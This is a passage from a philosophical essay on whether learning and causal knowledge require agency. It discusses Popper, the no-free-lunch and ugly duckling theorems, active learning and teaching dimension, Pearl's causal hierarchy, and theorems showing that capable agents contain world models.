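Agency may also depend on learning. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that nothing can be an agent until it has learned. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must be its own, not just something a designer or programmer put there. Räz thinks a system comes to own this mechanism by finding out what works. A baby, he says, acquires the ability to act by pushing the world and noting how it pushes back.

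Räz uses a simple artificial learner to show how this might happen. An attacker moves left or right along a line, showing an arrow before each step, and the learner has to block it by moving the same way. At first the arrows mean nothing to the learner, and it moves at random. Each time it succeeds, the learning rule makes it more likely to move that way when it sees that arrow. The designers fixed the rule but left open how the learner would respond to each arrow, and Räz considers this a rudimentary form of control that they have handed over to it.

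If all learning required agency, and all agency required learning, neither could ever begin. Anyone who agrees with Räz must therefore accept that some learning takes place in a thing that is not yet an agent. This holds even if learning and agency develop together. Butlin holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually as they learn, but also that a move is not an action until learning helps to explain it. DQN's first moves were random, so the process that turned it into an agent began before it had performed any action.

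A better way to resist the conclusion is to deny that agency has to be learned. A newborn foal stands up within an hour or two and walks to its mother, and it seems strange to say that the foal isn't acting. Evolution may have given it enough control to count as an agent from the start. In that case an animal could have agency before it had learned anything, although that agency would come from natural selection, which neither acts nor has needs.

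## What learning theory proves about assumptions and chosen examples

Popper argued that a learner cannot recognise a repetition without a point of view that makes certain similarities count. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can extract from data and what resources they need to do it, has since produced theorems that support this claim. But the theorems also help show how little a point of view has to contain. Other results measure what a learner gains by selecting its own data, which is one meaning of "agency".

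### The ugly duckling

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that he named after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling. Suppose two swans and a grey duckling are on a pond, with one swan in front. We can describe them by colour, by position, or by any combination of the two that uses "and", "or" and "not". If we count two descriptions as the same when they fit the same birds, there are only eight, because each description either fits or doesn't fit each of the three birds, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

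| Description | Front swan | Rear swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and not white | no | no | no |
| At the front | yes | no | no |
| White but not at the front | no | yes | no |
| Not white | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| At the front or not white | yes | no | yes |
| Not at the front | no | yes | yes |
| White or not white | yes | yes | yes |

The two swans share exactly two descriptions, "white" and "white or not white". The duckling also shares two descriptions with each swan. If we measure resemblance by the number of shared descriptions, the duckling resembles each swan as much as the swans resemble each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's general version, which is that any two of *n* things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

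Whether "at the front or not white" looks contrived depends on the language. If a language had a single word for it, say "frey", its speakers could define "white" as "at the front or not frey", and "white" would look contrived to them. Goodman had made a similar point about emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, yet we expect the ones we dig up after that date to be green. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

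One response is that only some descriptions correspond to real properties. David Armstrong accepted no negative or disjunctive properties, so he would have excluded "at the front or not white". Blumson argues that Armstrong's theory implies something equally absurd, that nothing has more than one property and so no two things resemble each other at all. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. If "white" counts three times and every other description once, the two swans score 4 and the other pairs score 2.

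Whether the weights reflect somebody's interests or real divisions in nature matters to Popper's claim. A property is important *to* somebody, so weighting by importance brings in an interest. But if nature divides into kinds, as chemists believe it divides into elements, a set of weights could be right without anyone caring about the result. Engineers who build pattern-recognition systems face a practical version of the problem. According to the website 37steps, they could add many combinations of their original measurements, but they realise that the system would then fit chance features of its sample, so they stay close to the original measurements, which somebody with a good idea has to choose.

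### No free lunch

The second result concerns prediction. Suppose a forager knows of three kinds of mushroom, red, brown and yellow, and each is either poisonous or harmless, which gives eight possibilities. She learns that the red and brown kinds are poisonous, which rules out six. The yellow kind is poisonous in one of the remaining two possibilities and harmless in the other. Both fit everything she has seen, so her evidence alone gives her no reason to prefer either.

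More evidence doesn't help predict the cases that are still unseen. If mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds. Someone who has tested 1,000 of them for poison has 24 left, and those 24 could be poisonous or safe in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations, all consistent with her results. Each untested kind is poisonous in exactly half of these combinations. Predicting that it will be like the most similar kind she has tested is therefore right in as many combinations as predicting the opposite.

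In 1996, David Wolpert proved general theorems of this sort, called the "no free lunch" theorems. As Andrews (2025) puts the result in *The Immortal Science of ML*, no learning algorithm does better than others across all possible environments if every environment is equally likely. That condition is strong, because nearly all possible environments are patternless and we have no reason to think ours was drawn from them at random. The theorems therefore allow learning to succeed in the actual world, but they imply that where it does, the learner's assumptions happen to suit the world. The forager's difficulty doesn't depend on the condition, since two possibilities fit her data however likely each is.

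Computer scientists call whatever breaks the tie an inductive bias. It can limit what a learner is able to represent. The predictor of wet and dry days, for example, has no way to represent weather that depends on the day before yesterday. A bias can also rule nothing out and merely rank the possibilities, as a prior does. A prior is a set of probabilities that a learner starts with before it has any data. Suppose we build a mushroom predictor with a prior that gives a probability of 0.45 to "all three are poisonous", 0.45 to "none is", and shares the remaining 0.1 equally among the six mixed cases, so that each gets about 0.017. After the red and brown mushrooms turn out to be poisonous, the probability that the yellow one is too becomes

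$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.017} \approx 0.96$$

If the prior had instead given 0.01 to each uniform case and split 0.98 among the mixed ones, the same two mushrooms would have led to a probability of about 0.06. A prior that weights all eight cases equally gives 0.5, and an equal prior would still give 0.5 for the last kind of mushroom however many other kinds came before it.

The eight numbers in the predictor's prior are a set of expectations, and they are enough to give it a point of view in Popper's sense, even though it has no interest in mushrooms and no question about them. Whoever chose those numbers may have had an interest in mushrooms, but the predictor would give the same answer if rolling dice had produced the same numbers. Dice would usually produce a bad prior, which is a reason to expect some history of design or selection behind a good one.

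The architecture of a neural network can also break ties between explanations that fit the data equally well, without listing the possibilities. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, gives two sentences that a language model might be trained on, "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'". The last word changes from "Hund" to "chat", but so do three earlier words, and these sentences alone don't show which of the three changes is responsible. Pietsch notes that when a layer of a network has fewer units than the layer before it, the network has to compress its input, which pushes it towards a simple solution. For instance, it might treat the three earlier words as a single expression. That may be wrong, but the network now has a generalisation that further sentences can correct.

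### Whether Popper was vindicated

Andrews uses these results to argue against what the paper calls the "theory-free ideal", the hope that scientists with enough data and a learning algorithm could do without theories. Some enthusiasts have claimed that large bodies of data will "speak for themselves". A report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard use of machine learning in science as looking for hidden patterns without considering where the data came from. Andrews replies that people bring in theory when they decide what to measure, what to predict and what will count as success. One of the paper's main examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and the program receives related chains along with the one whose shape it has to predict. The related chains are useful because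 of a fact about biology that the designers already knew, which is that amino acids that vary together across related proteins may touch when the chain folds, even if they are far apart along it.

Andrews agrees with Popper that theory has to come first, but disagrees that science can do without induction. But the paper's argument moves rather quickly from the need for a bias to the need for theory. AlphaFold is evidence that knowing some biology helped, but the no-free-lunch theorems require only that something favour one generalisation over another. Andrews counts the choice of a class of models as a theoretical assumption. If we use "theory" that way, the mushroom predictor has one too, and having a theory no longer involves understanding anything.

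Pietsch reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He holds that large language models are inductive because their makers assume only things like the number of layers and the number of units in each, which frame the process of inference but are not about language. On his account, training determines which words affect what comes next, much as a person in an unfamiliar living room learns which switch controls which light by flipping one at a time. Suppose the next word in a text is "Hund". If replacing "German" with "French" earlier in the text changes the next word to "chien", the language matters, but if replacing "word" with "token" leaves "Hund" unchanged, that substitution doesn't matter.

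But an assumption about inference can also be an assumption about the subject. Pietsch says that ordinary neural networks could not handle the way a word may depend on another one far back in the text, and that a mechanism called attention solved this. Attention is useful for language because languages contain such dependencies. Its inventors didn't need to know any German grammar, so Pietsch is right that the assumptions are thin, but they are not neutral about the subject.

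Pietsch is closer to Popper on repetition. Developers usually delete repeated sentences from the training text, which speeds up training and improves the model. This would be strange if learning consisted of forming habits through repetition, as Hume thought. Pietsch takes the practice as evidence that variety in the data matters more than the number of instances.

Others have tried to show that the machines follow Popper's method of guessing and eliminating errors. Buchholz and Raidl think that neural networks refute hypotheses as they learn. Pietsch objects that training changes a network slightly at each step instead of discarding it, and that it involves none of the bold guessing Popper admired. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, use a looser standard based on Donald Campbell's theory that all knowledge grows by producing variants and keeping the better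 ones. They count a variant however it was produced. By that standard, a network's training qualifies because it repeatedly tries new settings and keeps improvements, and so does the work of engineers who try one design after another.

Nielson and Elton admit that some learning doesn't seem to need trial and error. The straight line that best fits a set of points can be found by many small adjustments, but it can also be calculated directly from a formula. In a simpler case, the weather predictor's number moved from 0.5 towards 0.8 over many steps, but anyone could have got 0.8 at once by noticing that the weather repeated on eight days out of ten. Both methods give the same forecast, so trial and error can't be essential to what the predictor learned. Nielson and Elton do say that someone still has to supply a suitable prior, and that finding one takes trial and error.

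In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani complains that their definition covers almost any algorithm. He shows that even one of their proposed exceptions, a classifier that calculates a probability for each category and picks the most probable one, can be described as trying variants and selecting the best. Nielson answered that he had been looking for counterexamples to Campbell, not defending him. Masrani thinks there was never a conflict to resolve, and cites another of Popper's discussions of the induction machine, where Popper added that induction can't tell us whether conditions suit the machine's rule. That point is sound and agrees with the mathematics. Popper's explanation that the machine succeeds because we built its world to suit it doesn't apply well to language models, because nobody wrote the world's books to make them predictable for a network.

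In *Machine Guessing*, Miller defends the strictest form of Popper's view. He adds to the argument about similarity that a learner born expecting *some* regularity still doesn't know which one to expect. If someone lets a cat in after it scratches at the kitchen door, the cat still has to guess whether scratching works at any door or only at that one. Experience can only exclude guesses that fail. He concludes that learning machines, however impressive as engineering, are "devoid of methodological significance".

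The mushroom example supports Miller's logic, since the evidence only eliminated six of the eight cases. A fixed set of numbers then determined the choice between the remaining two. Miller can call that choice a guess, and would say that the people who use such a procedure have guessed that it suits the task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would call it induction, since it describes machine learning as automated induction. It accepts, though, that the method's success has not removed Hume's problem. *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) argues that induction occurs only when we apply a hypothesis to new cases, not when we select it to fit the data. These writers disagree about what to call the step beyond the evidence, but none of their accounts requires the learner to want something in order to take it.

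### Finding a break in a line

So far the learner has received its data without choosing it. To see what it gains by choosing, imagine an electrician looking for a break in a buried power line with 1,000 numbered junction boxes. Every box before the break is live and every box after it is dead.

She tests box 500. If it is live, the break is further on, so she tests box 750, and if that is dead, she tests box 625. Each test halves the stretch where the break could be. The break could be in any of 1,001 places, counting the two ends, and ten tests are enough to find it because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

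Suppose instead she has to rely on reports about boxes that somebody picked at random. To place the break exactly, she needs reports on the last live box and the first dead one. If no box comes up twice, she needs about 667 reports on average to get both. If boxes can come up again, the average is 1,500. The table gives the average length of line still in doubt, assuming the break is equally likely to be anywhere.

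| Boxes tested | Electrician chooses | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 667 |
| 5 | 31 | 286 |
| 10 | 1 | 167 |
| 100 | already found | 20 |

She needs far fewer tests this way, but only because she assumes that there is a single break, with live boxes on one side and dead ones on the other. If she were instead looking for one faulty seal among the boxes, finding a sound seal wouldn't help her locate the faulty one, and she might have to open 999 boxes whatever order she chose. If she could assume nothing, she would have to test every box, as the no-free-lunch argument implies. Choosing examples is therefore no substitute for a bias. It is also riskier in one respect, because a false meter reading at box 500 would send her to the wrong half of the line. With many random reports, she would probably notice that one was out of place.

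### Learning a device by testing it

In the power line example, choosing the tests reduced the number needed. Choosing examples can also spare the learner an impossible amount of calculation. The best-known example is about finite automata, simple devices that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of internal states, and then accept or reject the string. One such device accepts a string of *a*s and *b*s if it contains an even number of *a*s. It needs only two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

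In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a learner that can identify any such device by asking a teacher two kinds of query. It can ask whether the device accepts a particular string, or propose a complete device and ask whether it is right. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails.

With the device for even numbers of *a*s, the learner first tries the empty string, which the device accepts, then *a*, which the device rejects. The device must therefore be in different states after these two strings. The learner next tries *b*, which is accepted, so it provisionally assumes that *b* leaves the device in its first state. It then tries *aa*, which is accepted, and *ab*, which is rejected. These five tests are enough for it to propose a two-state device, which is correct. If the real rule had been that the number of *a*s must be divisible by three,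 the same tests would have led to a wrong proposal, and the teacher might have replied with the counterexample *aaa*. Angluin proved that the method always succeeds and that the work grows only moderately with the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples.

A learner that must work from given strings is much worse off. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest device that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that even predicting how an unknown device will treat new random strings is infeasible in general, provided that certain codes are hard to break. Angluin's learner can replace its second kind of query by checking its proposals on random strings, if a device that is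 nearly always right is good enough. Both learners then receive random examples, and the only advantage of Angluin's is that it can also choose its own strings.

These worst-case hardness results imply only that no fast procedure extracts the information from the examples every time; the examples may still contain it. Many devices are easier to learn, so we can't infer that a passive network will fail on the patterns it is given. Still, these results are the strongest mathematical evidence that selecting data can affect what a learner achieves in practice.

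### A teacher who picks the examples

A second electrician has already found the break, between boxes 617 and 618. She tells a colleague that 617 is live and 618 is dead. If he knows that the line has only one break, he can locate it from these two labels, which he did not choose. The learner that chose its own tests needed about ten to find the break.

Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied this situation in the 1990s. They defined the teaching dimension of a class of possible rules, C, as the number of labelled examples that a teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class, if she picks them as well as possible:

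$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min\{\,|T| : c \text{ is the only rule in } C \text{ that fits } T\,\}$$

Here T is a set of labelled examples and |T| is its size. The teaching dimension for the power line is 2. A teacher helps even more with the faulty seal. If exactly one seal is faulty, the teacher only has to point to it, while a learner on its own may need 999 tests. Suitable examples also make automata easier to learn. In 1992, José Oncina and Pedro García described a fast passive method that finds the right automaton if the strings it receives include a certain set, and every automaton has such a set of manageable size.

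The learner only has to discard the rules that don't fit, and he doesn't have to know that anyone is helping him. But he must already have a suitable bias, which here is the assumption of a single break. Without it, he could infer nothing about the other 998 boxes from the labels for 617 and 618.

A learner can therefore benefit from selected data without doing any of the selecting. That fits the weak form of the thesis that knowledge requires agency, because the second electrician had to find the break before she could teach anyone where it was. But even the weak form doesn't follow from the mathematics. A record of all 1,000 boxes, made by an automatic meter, would serve the colleague just as well as her two labels. Selection reduces the number of labels needed in this case, and a learner with enough data may not need it. Language models in pretraining receive a vast amount of text, much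 of it by people who chose their examples to make something clear to a reader. It is hard to say how much of what the models learn depends on the amount of text and how much on the choice of examples.

### Whether a query rule asks a question

A short program could find the break as well as the electrician does. It would store the numbers of the last box known to be live and the first known to be dead. It would request a test of the box midway between them, replace one of the stored numbers with that box's number, and stop when the two were adjacent. Computer scientists would call each request a query, but using that term doesn't make the request a question.

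The program has some features of inquiry. The gap between its two numbers corresponds to what is still unsettled, and every test bears on that gap. The program stops when the gap closes, which fits Jane Friedman's norm that nobody should inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. We would have much less reason to say that a program was finding anything out if it tested every hundredth box regardless of the results.

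However, the program can investigate only the question its designer fixed. Suppose the line has a second break further along, and a farmer's generator is feeding the far end. Some of the distant boxes are live, which the program's rule doesn't allow for, and it will report one break and stop. An electrician who hears that the farmer still has lights might wonder about the rest of the line. If asking a question includes being able to doubt its assumptions, only the electrician can ask one. By a less demanding standard, the program asks the same question repeatedly, though it seems more natural to say that its designer asked it once.

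The saving in tests is the same on either view. An electrician who cares about the result and a dozen-line program can both locate a single break with ten labels, because each chooses the next box based on the results so far. Angluin's learner also follows a fixed procedure.

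## What can be learned about causes without intervening

The electrician who tested junction boxes chose her data, but this only saved her time, and her tests did not change the power line. Intervening may matter more, because many people believe that observation alone can't show what causes what. In his book *Free Agents*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) claims that "understanding causality can't come from passive observation", because the relevant counterfactuals often don't arise. He argues that even if Y regularly follows X, the only way to know that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He infers that artificial general intelligence won't arise in systems that only receive data, and that it may have to be acquired by acting on the world.

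A blog post about this passage, *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), suggests that training a language model involves agency on a very small scale, since the training engine guesses each next word and then modifies the model. But the guess doesn't affect which word comes next, so it is not an intervention.

Mitchell's example of a regularity without causation is night following day. We know that day doesn't cause night because we know that the earth turns, not because anyone has prevented a day to see whether night still came. Mitchell could reply that astronomy relies on physics that people have tested by moving smaller objects. That is plausible, but it means that someone can know about a cause without having intervened on it, if they can combine their observations with something learned elsewhere.

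### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers how one observation should change our expectations about another, for example whether a customer who buys toothpaste is likely to buy floss. The second, doing, covers what would happen if we changed something, such as doubling the price of the toothpaste. Old sales records don't settle this, because the shop may have raised its prices only when its competitors did. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently, for example whether a headache that stopped after someone took an aspirin would have stopped anyway.

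Pearl writes these three kinds of probability as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′). The last is the probability that Y would have had the value y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. He holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Suppose a watchman can see two lamps, X and Y, on a panel, but not the wiring behind it. Every minute he writes down which lamps are lit. Each is lit half the time, and 80% of the time they are either both lit or both unlit.

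| | Y lit | Y unlit |
|---|---|---|
| X lit | 40% | 10% |
| X unlit | 10% | 40% |

X might control Y, with Y copying X 80% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. Y might control X in the same way. Or a hidden switch might control both, with X always copying the switch and Y copying it 80% of the time. All three wirings produce the same table. But suppose somebody reaches behind the panel and holds X on, which disconnects it from whatever normally controls it. Y will then be lit 80% of the time if X controls it, and half the time if not.

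| Wiring | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y controls X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden switch controls both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the watchman kept writing for another million minutes, he would only get more precise estimates of the same four percentages. A passive predictor trained on his log would make the same forecasts, with the same expected loss, whatever the wiring. So Mitchell is right about someone who has only this log.

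But intervening doesn't reveal everything either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example in which half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A perfect experiment would give the same result in both cases. Yet if a patient takes the drug and dies, she would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second. Her doctor can't find out which is true, because he can't both treat her and leave her untreated. Mitchell's reason for distrusting observation, that the relevant counterfactuals don't arise, therefore also applies to experiments that try to explain a single case.

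### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues showed that the watchman's difficulty is normal. They represent a situation by a structural causal model, which lists some variables, the mechanism that sets the value of each, and the probabilities of any outside influences. The levels collapse for a model if the facts at a lower level determine everything about a higher one. They proved in the causal hierarchy theorem that this almost never happens. If somebody picked a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that its levels collapse would be zero.

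Observations alone never determine the answers to all questions about interventions. Whatever the true model is, another model fits all the same observations but gives different answers about interventions. When variables are correlated, for instance, a single hidden cause could always explain the correlation. More data or a faster computer would not resolve this ambiguity.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result concerns data without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal inference needs assumptions as well as data, and they show that observational data can be enough under certain assumptions. If we know which variables directly affect which others, and no hidden factor affects more than one of them, we can calculate the effect of any intervention from observations alone.

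The tenant with the damp wall could do this without tossing a coin. Suppose half of all days are fine, and she opens her window on 80% of fine days but only 20% of wet ones. The wall is dry on 90% of fine days and 30% of wet days, whatever she does with the window. Her records will then show a dry wall on 78% of the days when the window was open and 42% of the days when it was closed, although the window makes no difference. If she knows that the weather is the only thing that affects both, she can work out the effect of opening it from the formula

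$$P(\text{dry} \mid do(\text{open})) = \sum_z P(\text{dry} \mid \text{open}, z)\,P(z)$$

where *z* is the weather. This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the calculation for a closed window gives 0.6 too.

Pearl points out that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. If her upstairs neighbour runs a leaky bath only when her window is closed, she will get the wrong answer, and she won't be able to tell from her records of the weather, the window and the wall. Her assumption plays the same role as an inductive bias.

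### Finding causes by observation alone

Some assumptions are much less specific than the tenant's. Suppose a kitchen alarm sounds when toast burns and also when its battery runs low. Burnt toast and low batteries are unrelated, but they become related if we consider only the times when the alarm sounds, because if no toast is burnt then the battery is probably low. Someone who recorded these three things but knew nothing about alarms could conclude that the alarm causes neither of the others. If it caused both, or if one caused the other by way of the alarm, burnt toast and low batteries would tend to occur together in the full records.

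This conclusion assumes faithfulness, meaning that things don't appear unrelated merely because several influences cancel out. This assumption fails, for example, when a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees by burning more gas on cold days. The gas meter and the indoor thermometer would then appear unrelated, even though the gas heats the house. To conclude that burnt toast *causes* the alarm to sound, we must also assume that no hidden factor causes both. Many patterns don't reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y can produce exactly the same observations as the reverse chain.

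With numerical data, the shape of the random variation can reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose a machine rolls a die and displays the result as X. It then tosses a coin, adds 1 for heads or nothing for tails, and displays the total as Y. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values, so the uncertainty about Y is always the same. The uncertainty about X, however, depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6. So the prediction error is independent of the number we start from only when we predict the effect from the cause.

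*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) turned this asymmetry into LiNGAM, a method that can recover all the causal relations among a set of variables. It assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random disturbance, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the disturbances don't follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. For two variables, according to *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013), the direction can be recovered unless the cause and the disturbance are both Gaussian. However, the sum of many small independent influences tends to be roughly Gaussian, so this exception may matter quite often.

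In a natural experiment, the cause varies more or less at random without a researcher's intervention. In 1969 the United States government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men to draft for the Vietnam War, and the economist Joshua Angrist later used the draft lottery to study how military service affects earnings. Comparing all veterans with other men would have been misleading, because men who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 35% of the men with unlucky birthdays served, compared with 20% of the others, and that the unlucky group later earned $150 a year less on average. If an unlucky birthday lowered earnings only by making men serve, then the whole difference comes from the extra 15% who served, and service lowered their earnings by an average of 150 ÷ 0.15, or $1,000 a year.

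Here the lottery is an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the cause and affects the outcome only through that change. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) lists instrumental variables among the techniques for estimating the effects of interventions from observational data. It is hard to be sure that a variable has no other effect on the outcome. For example, some men with unlucky birthdays may have stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result.

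Government officials intervened in the lives of these men, even though Angrist didn't. In other natural experiments, nobody intervenes. Many people in East Asia inherit a gene variant that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less. Chance largely determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so researchers have used this variant to study how alcohol affects blood pressure. The researchers still had to ask a question and choose their data, but these are different kinds of agency from intervening.

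### Other people's experiments

An easier way to learn about causes is to read about an experiment that someone else has done. Suppose an electrician sometimes tosses a coin, switches X on or off accordingly, and marks those minutes in the watchman's log. A reader who looks only at the marked minutes when X was on can see whether Y was lit 80% of the time or 50%. Without the marks, the reader couldn't separate the electrician's minutes from the rest. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that the reader needs information about interventions, but someone else can have made them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a system can even learn how to experiment from records of this kind.

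Pearl concluded that a system that only optimises some property of observed data is limited to the level of seeing. That conclusion holds if none of the data come from interventions and the system has no causal assumptions. It less clearly applies to a system that learns from text, because people have written a great deal about what happened when they changed something. Scientists also learn most of what they know about causes by reading about experiments they didn't do themselves.

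Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. They assumed no hidden variables, no sampling bias and no feedback loops. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough. If each can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, and in the worst case necessary. With 16 variables this means 5 experiments instead of 15, and with 1,024 variables, 11 instead of 1,023. Fewer are needed because one experiment can test the effects of many variables together.

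An "experiment" here includes as many trials as it takes to estimate the probabilities accurately, so the work could still be enormous. But a device that tossed coins and set switches according to the results could produce all the data. Intervening, like selecting data, therefore doesn't require goals or questions.

### Whether the idea of a cause depends on acting

All this assumes that a passive learner can understand what a cause is. Michael Dummett doubted that it could fully share our notion of cause. In "Bringing About the Past" (1964), he imagined intelligent trees that, like the Weather Watchers, can observe the world but can't act on it. He allowed that they might have some notion of cause, but he thought ours is essentially connected to intentional action. On our notion, if one thing causes another and we can bring about the first, it must make sense to do so in order to get the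 second.

Dummett asked whether it could ever make sense to do something now to make something else have happened already. In his example, the young men of a tribe travel for two days to a lion hunt, hunt for two days and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over by the last two. He needs to know whether it is worth dancing on those last two days. A tree that had watched many hunts might notice that the men were usually brave when the chief danced to the end, but it would have no decision to make.

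In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price turned the link between causation and action into a theory. They proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to colour. On one view of colour, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so the idea of red depends on what it is like to see it. They suggested that the idea of a cause similarly depends on what it is like to act.

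Critics object that "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price replied that we know what bringing something about is from our own experience of doing things, before we have any general idea of cause. Another problem is that some causes are beyond anyone's control, such as the movement of the continental plates that led to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price answered that such causes resemble others that people can control, such as those in seismologists' models. But the models may differ from the real plates in ways that matter, and it is hard to say which ways matter without already knowing what causes earthquakes.

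The philosopher James Woodward also connects causation with intervention, but his account doesn't require an agent. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises his 2003 account as treating causal claims as claims about what happens under interventions. For Woodward, an intervention on X is anything that changes X, overrides its usual causes, and affects Y only through X, if at all. It must also be unrelated to any other causes of Y. None of these conditions mentions people or actions, so a falling book that knocks against the panel and jams lamp X on may be as good an intervention as the electrician's. Woodward's definition uses causal terms, so it can't explain causation to someone with no idea of it, but we can apply it without knowing in advance whether X affects Y.

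Woodward's account seems better than Menzies and Price's because there were causes long before there were agents. If he is right, Dummett's trees could have our idea of a cause, and could learn about causes by watching storms break off one another's branches. Even if Menzies and Price are right, a creature that never acts might still be able to know causal facts, just as a man blind from birth can learn from other people that ripe tomatoes are red, although he may not fully understand what red is.

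### What a capable agent must know

Two recent theorems connect causal knowledge with agents, which may seem to support Mitchell. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that still choose well after their surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She must make good decisions at once, without trying things at random. They proved that any agent that can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

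The watchman's lamps can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be lit. Someone tells it that a device will hold Y off with probability *q*, and will otherwise hold X on. If X controls Y, then Y will be lit with probability 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so the agent should bet on "lit" until *q* reaches 0.375 and on "unlit" after that. If X doesn't control Y, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − *q*), and the agent should bet on "unlit" whenever *q* is above zero. So a person who knows nothing about the wiring can work it out from a good agent's bets, by gradually raising *q* and noting when the agent switches. If the bets are slightly worse than the best possible, the model recovered from them is slightly inaccurate.

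Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. This assumption holds for ordinary tasks such as labelling pictures, so their "agent" could be the kind of classifier that Butlin does not call an agent. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

The second theorem is about goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can achieve many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to *n* steps. They assumed that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which has a finite number of states. For each action, there is a probability P that it will turn one given state into another. If the agent's chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, then anyone can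 work out an estimate, P̂, of each of these probabilities from its choices, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. If the agent is competent, its choice indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate must be within about 0.11 of the truth when *n* is 50, and within about 0.03 when *n* is 500. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that can see only part of their environment.

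An agent can have goals without needing a world model. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that always does as well as possible when it must achieve its goal on the next step, but nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also caution that their theorem doesn't prove that a capable agent uses its world model to plan, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

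Both theorems imply that any sufficiently capable agent has a model of the world, but neither implies that only agents can have one. Anyone who can guide tourists around Venice without getting lost must know the streets, but a man who has spent years studying maps of Venice might know them too. Mitchell's argument depends on the claim that nothing can acquire causal knowledge without acting, which doesn't follow from either theorem.

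Richens and colleagues' own experiment counts slightly against him. They trained an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using records of randomly chosen actions and their results. The agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover a fairly accurate world model from its choices. The records came from interventions, but not from the agent's own attempts to achieve or find out anything.

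Richens and Everitt add that training an agent to succeed in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn the right one if its training data fit several. An agent that had seen only the watchman's log would not know when to change its bet, however strong its incentive to win.

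## Evidence from scientific practice: accidental discovery and research without a hypothesis

Popper held that nobody observes anything without first having a problem. Some scientists' accounts of their own work seem to contradict this, because they describe finding things they weren't looking for or gathering data with no hypothesis to test. Popper denied that there is any logic of discovery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so he could accept that a good idea may come from a lucky accident. But the details of a discovery can still be evidence for or against his claim about observation.

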